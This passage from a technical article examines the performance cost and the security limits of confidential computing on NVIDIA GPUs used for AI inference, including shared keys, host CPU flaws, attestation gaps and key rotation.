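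NVIDIA's own tests on the newer B300 show somewhat larger losses. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. The tests ran a Qwen model with 397 billion weights at 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%, and it fell by more than 2% in 12 of the 14 cases.

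Jain and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 10% to 20% extra delay. Differences in software or measurement errors could explain much of the gap. In one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs, a workload appeared to lose 16% because previous programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state. After a clean restart, the loss was 2%.

None of these figures shows what encrypting HBM would cost, because the measured slowdowns come from encrypted links and commands.

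### What encryption does not cover

A processor must decrypt data before computing with it, so scratchpads and registers hold readable values whether or not the chip encrypts its DRAM. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, each GPU is assigned to a single virtual machine, which keeps other tenants from running kernels on it at the same time. Programs inside that virtual machine can still share the GPU, and one might read another's leftover data if the hardware doesn't clear the registers.

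Encryption also can't keep customers' data separate when it shares a key. Cloudflare's leak would still have happened inside a confidential virtual machine, because the serving engine had permission to read every page of the KV cache, and the hardware would have decrypted other customers' pages for it. A bug that makes a server return parts of its own memory would also return readable prompts. The service's owner can either give each customer a separate virtual machine, which requires loading a copy of the model in each one, or rely on the engine to clear its pages.

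A flaw in the host's processor can undo the GPU's protection as well. The tenant's virtual machine holds the keys for the connection and receives the prompts before the GPU does. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into it effectively defeats the GPU's confidential mode. They cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's systems. One describes BadRAM, an attack that exploits memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory cells. Vendors can fix many such flaws with updates, but a tenant depends on the provider to install them.

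Attestation helps only if the tenant acts on the result. NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode that encrypts traffic but exposes performance measurements that could reveal what a program is doing. Normally, the GPU refuses work until someone marks it as ready after attestation. In developer mode, according to NVIDIA's release notes, it is already marked as ready. Attestation would fail in this mode, but a tenant who skips it might not notice that the mode is on.

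Finally, cryptographic erasure happens only when the key changes. A virtual machine that runs for six months keeps the same memory key throughout, so software inside it can still read any prompt that hasn't been overwritten. The keys that encrypt traffic between host and GPU can also last too long. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not yet support replacing them during a session on the B200 or on groups of Hopper GPUs working together. NVIDIA warned that, on the Hopper groups, someone with full control of the host could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it later. An attacker who stole a single key might then be able to read months of prompts.

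For those Hopper groups, NVIDIA's remedy is to shut down the virtual machine and start it again, which creates new keys. Reloading the weights may be fast enough for an operator to do this every night. If a model uses 53 GB on each of eight GPUs, and all eight load at once at 10 GB per second each, loading would take about 5 seconds. Starting the virtual machine and repeating the attestation would add to this, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure either step.
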